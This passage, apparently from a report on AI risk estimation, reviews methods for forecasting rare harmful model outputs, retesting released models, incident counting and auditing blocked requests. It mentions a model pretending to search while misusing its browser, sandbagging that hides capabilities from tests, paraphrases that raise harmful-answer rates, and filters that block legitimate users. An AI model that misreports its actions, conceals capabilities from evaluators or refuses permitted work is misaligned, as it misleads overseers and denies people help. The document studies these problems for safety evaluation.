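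*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses the related question of when governments could safely relax an agreement restricting AI development. It treats a lack of incidents as weak evidence for relaxing the limits, because models built under the restrictions may be a poor guide to models built without them.

### Predicting rare behaviour from limited tests

Because there are so few models to count, researchers can try to learn more from each one. A developer might test a model on thousands of questions before release, but users may send it billions, and some failures are too rare to appear in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict those failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

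An ordinary test records whether an answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead measure the *probability* that a question produces a harmful answer, which can be tiny without being zero. Much of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, so the method predicts how high these will go as the number of questions grows. Let $p_n$ be the probability that only one question in $n$ exceeds, and convert it to a score $\psi_n = -\ln(-\ln p_n)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that high scores follow a straight line:

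$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = k - m\,\psi_n.$$

Jones and colleagues estimate the constants $k$ and $m$ from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger values of $n$.

Suppose the worst question in 100 produces a harmful answer one time in a million, and the worst in 1,000 does so one time in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. If that trend continues, it will fall by another third with every further tenfold increase in questions. The worst question in 10,000 would produce a harmful answer about one time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one time in 60. A developer who asked 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly see no harmful answers.

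In the main experiment, the researchers generated questions meant to draw out instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured how likely models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet were to give one particular harmful answer. When they used 900 questions to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result.

Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst question were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least about 3,000. Many of these errors may not matter in practice, since they concern very small probabilities, and the average error in absolute terms was under two percentage points.

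The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the questions did so in 72%. Extrapolating from typical questions thus made underestimates more common, and the researchers point out that these are the errors that give a developer a false sense of security.

The forecasts covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, far short of the billions of queries a popular model receives. The researchers also assumed that users' questions resemble the test questions, but an attacker may change tactics after each refusal. And they had to choose the harmful behaviour in advance, so the method cannot detect a skill that nobody thought to test.

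Measuring small probabilities by asking a model the same question thousands of times takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use less by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

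They also found that a single answer can reveal little. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful questions, 1.6% of the questions drew a harmful answer. When it answered each question 10,000 times, 74% drew at least one harmful answer. Small changes in wording also mattered. For one question, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was five in a trillion, but the worst of 25 paraphrases raised it to 1.5 in 1,000, 300 million times as high.

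Angell and colleagues used their estimates to predict the worst case among unseen questions. The estimates predicted it well, but the study extrapolated only from about 2,300 questions to about 5,400. The models they tested were small, answered one question at a time and did not use extended reasoning.

OpenAI has tested its forecasts on real releases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that users had held with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at what the model did after release. (They had improved the method after the release, so these were not quite forecasts in the ordinary sense.)

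Over several releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But for GPT-5.4 it was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Its largest error was a 21-fold underestimate of how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. It predicted 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they may be able to fix.

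The researchers also applied a version of the clean-record calculation to an audit of about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4, which found no new type of misbehaviour. They calculated that this rules out new types that occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, provided the audit would notice any type that appeared at least ten times. At a billion replies a day, a type just below that rate would still produce nearly 30,000 cases daily. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

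Replaying real conversations may help with sandbagging. An automatic detector classified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. However, ordinary users rarely ask for help with a virus, so a model could behave normally in every replayed conversation and still have a dangerous skill. All these methods estimate how often a model behaves badly, whereas $u$ depends on how often developers misjudge what their models can do.

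### Retesting released models

The most direct way to estimate $u$ is to choose released models at random and retest them in dangerous domains with better elicitation. The testers would compare each result with the developer's conclusion at release and note which safeguards the developer had used. A higher score would count as a serious upward miss only if it would have changed the developer's decision. Random selection matters because testing only the most suspicious models would overestimate $u$.

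Testers should also run each model with both the tools that existed at its release and newer ones. If the model is dangerous only with the newer tools, the developer failed to predict how people would improve it. If it is already dangerous with the older tools, the original test was inadequate.

Researchers have done some of this retesting. The Naptime project retested GPT-4 Turbo with better elicitation, but it compared the result with an earlier benchmark score, not with a developer's safety assessment. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite work by METR in which better elicitation improved results on some tasks much more than switching to a newer model did. They leave retesting published results to future work, but propose a 13-item checklist for recording how researchers tested a model, which would make such retests easier.

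A study of 50 models could show that underestimates are common, but even if it found none, it could not show that they occur in fewer than one in 100 models. It would also fail to detect any ability that a model concealed from both sets of testers. The testers would need the developers' cooperation, because outsiders may be unable to switch off a model's refusals or use a model the developer has withdrawn.

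### Forecasts that count underestimates more heavily

Forecasters could record predictions about dangerous capabilities before each model release. To test whether evaluations miss capabilities, they should make predictions about a model that its developer has already assessed. For example, if the developer concluded that the model could not complete a particular attack, forecasters could estimate the chance that someone will show within a year that it can.

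The scoring should reflect the difference in harm between the two errors. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe a family of penalties that can do this. One older member of the family gives a forecaster who says $p$, when the true probability is $q$, a penalty of

$$\frac{q}{p} - \ln\frac{q}{p} - 1.$$

If the truth is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% gets a penalty of 6.7, and a forecast of 10% gets 1.4. A forecaster still does best by stating an honest probability rather than exaggerating. The older penalty becomes infinite for a forecast of zero, so Parulekar and Liu adjust it to keep it finite. Questions about more severe outcomes could then receive more weight in the total.

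Which estimation method scores best can depend on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. In experiments on very small language models, Parulekar and Liu's method of estimating rare events usually did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates counted much more. The researchers knew the true probabilities in these experiments. Real forecasters would need many questions with known outcomes before their scores meant much, and there are rarely enough such questions about catastrophes.

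The Forecasting Research Institute has begun recording forecasts in a dangerous domain. Before the Active Site results came out, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how hypothetical results from a 2026 repeat of the trial would change their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak. If 25% of novices with models succeeded, and 5% of those without, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. Having these answers on record makes it harder to dismiss an inconvenient result afterwards. They also suggest that even a very strong result would raise most forecasters' estimates only about fourfold.

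### Larger laboratory trials

A repeat of the Active Site trial with newer models would give better evidence about uplift, but it would have to be large to detect a small effect. If models raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, a trial with about 50 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the same chance would require about 435 people in each group. At the first trial's cost per participant, the larger trial would cost about $11 million, which is small compared with the billions of dollars a year at stake in Righetti's estimates.

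Later trials could follow the design of the first, and Parry and colleagues have already collected forecasts for repeats in 2026 and 2030. Using the same tasks would make the results comparable. Adding a third group that uses the 2025 models, if they are still available, would help to distinguish the effect of better models from that of participants becoming better at using AI.

Such a trial measures what beginners can do with harmless materials over a few weeks. It cannot show how many people would attempt an attack or how much a model would help an expert. To keep the results current, researchers could recruit participants continuously and give each new group the latest models.

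### Incident reports with a known number of deployments

Several organisations already count AI incidents. Stanford's AI Index recorded 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which cites these figures, argues that they are severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 set high thresholds for reporting.

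Even a complete count of incidents would not give a rate without a measure of how much people used AI. The number of incidents rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. If use doubled, incidents per use fell by 22%, but if use grew by only a quarter, they rose by 24%. Drug regulators face the same problem, and they advise against calculating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports by doctors and patients.

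A more useful system would have every developer report how many models it had deployed and how heavily people used them, even if it had no incidents. Each incident report would state what the developer had believed about the relevant capability and which safeguards were active. Investigators could then distinguish underestimates of capability from containment failures, such as the one at Irregular.

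They would still struggle to decide how much of the harm to attribute to the model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that the AI Risk Repository, another database, counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, but a criminal might have done the same damage with a search engine. Even an excellent reporting system would give only a lower bound on $u$, because a capability that nobody has used yet causes no incidents.

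### Auditing precautions

The harm from false alarms needs the same kind of study. A developer could randomly sample the requests that its filters blocked or sent to a weaker model, and have independent biologists and security specialists judge how many were legitimate. It could then ask some affected users how much time they lost and whether they found the help elsewhere. If the developer also published the total number of blocked requests, outsiders could estimate $C$.

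Parts of such an audit already exist in OpenAI's prediction that it would reroute very little traffic and in the complaints Vaughan collected. The actual share of traffic rerouted, together with a reviewed sample, would show whether the prediction was right and how much harm the interruptions caused.

The auditors would also have to retest the model without a restriction to find out whether it was needless. A harmless result would give the developer a reason to remove the restriction, though it would not prove that the original decision was wrong. The auditors could then record how long the developer took to remove it.

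An audit of blocked requests would miss biologists who never asked because they expected a refusal, and attackers who gave up for the same reason. Reviewers would also misjudge some of the requests they saw. For example, a reviewer who saw only the text of the requests that Hugging Face's security team sent after the July intrusion might have blocked them too.
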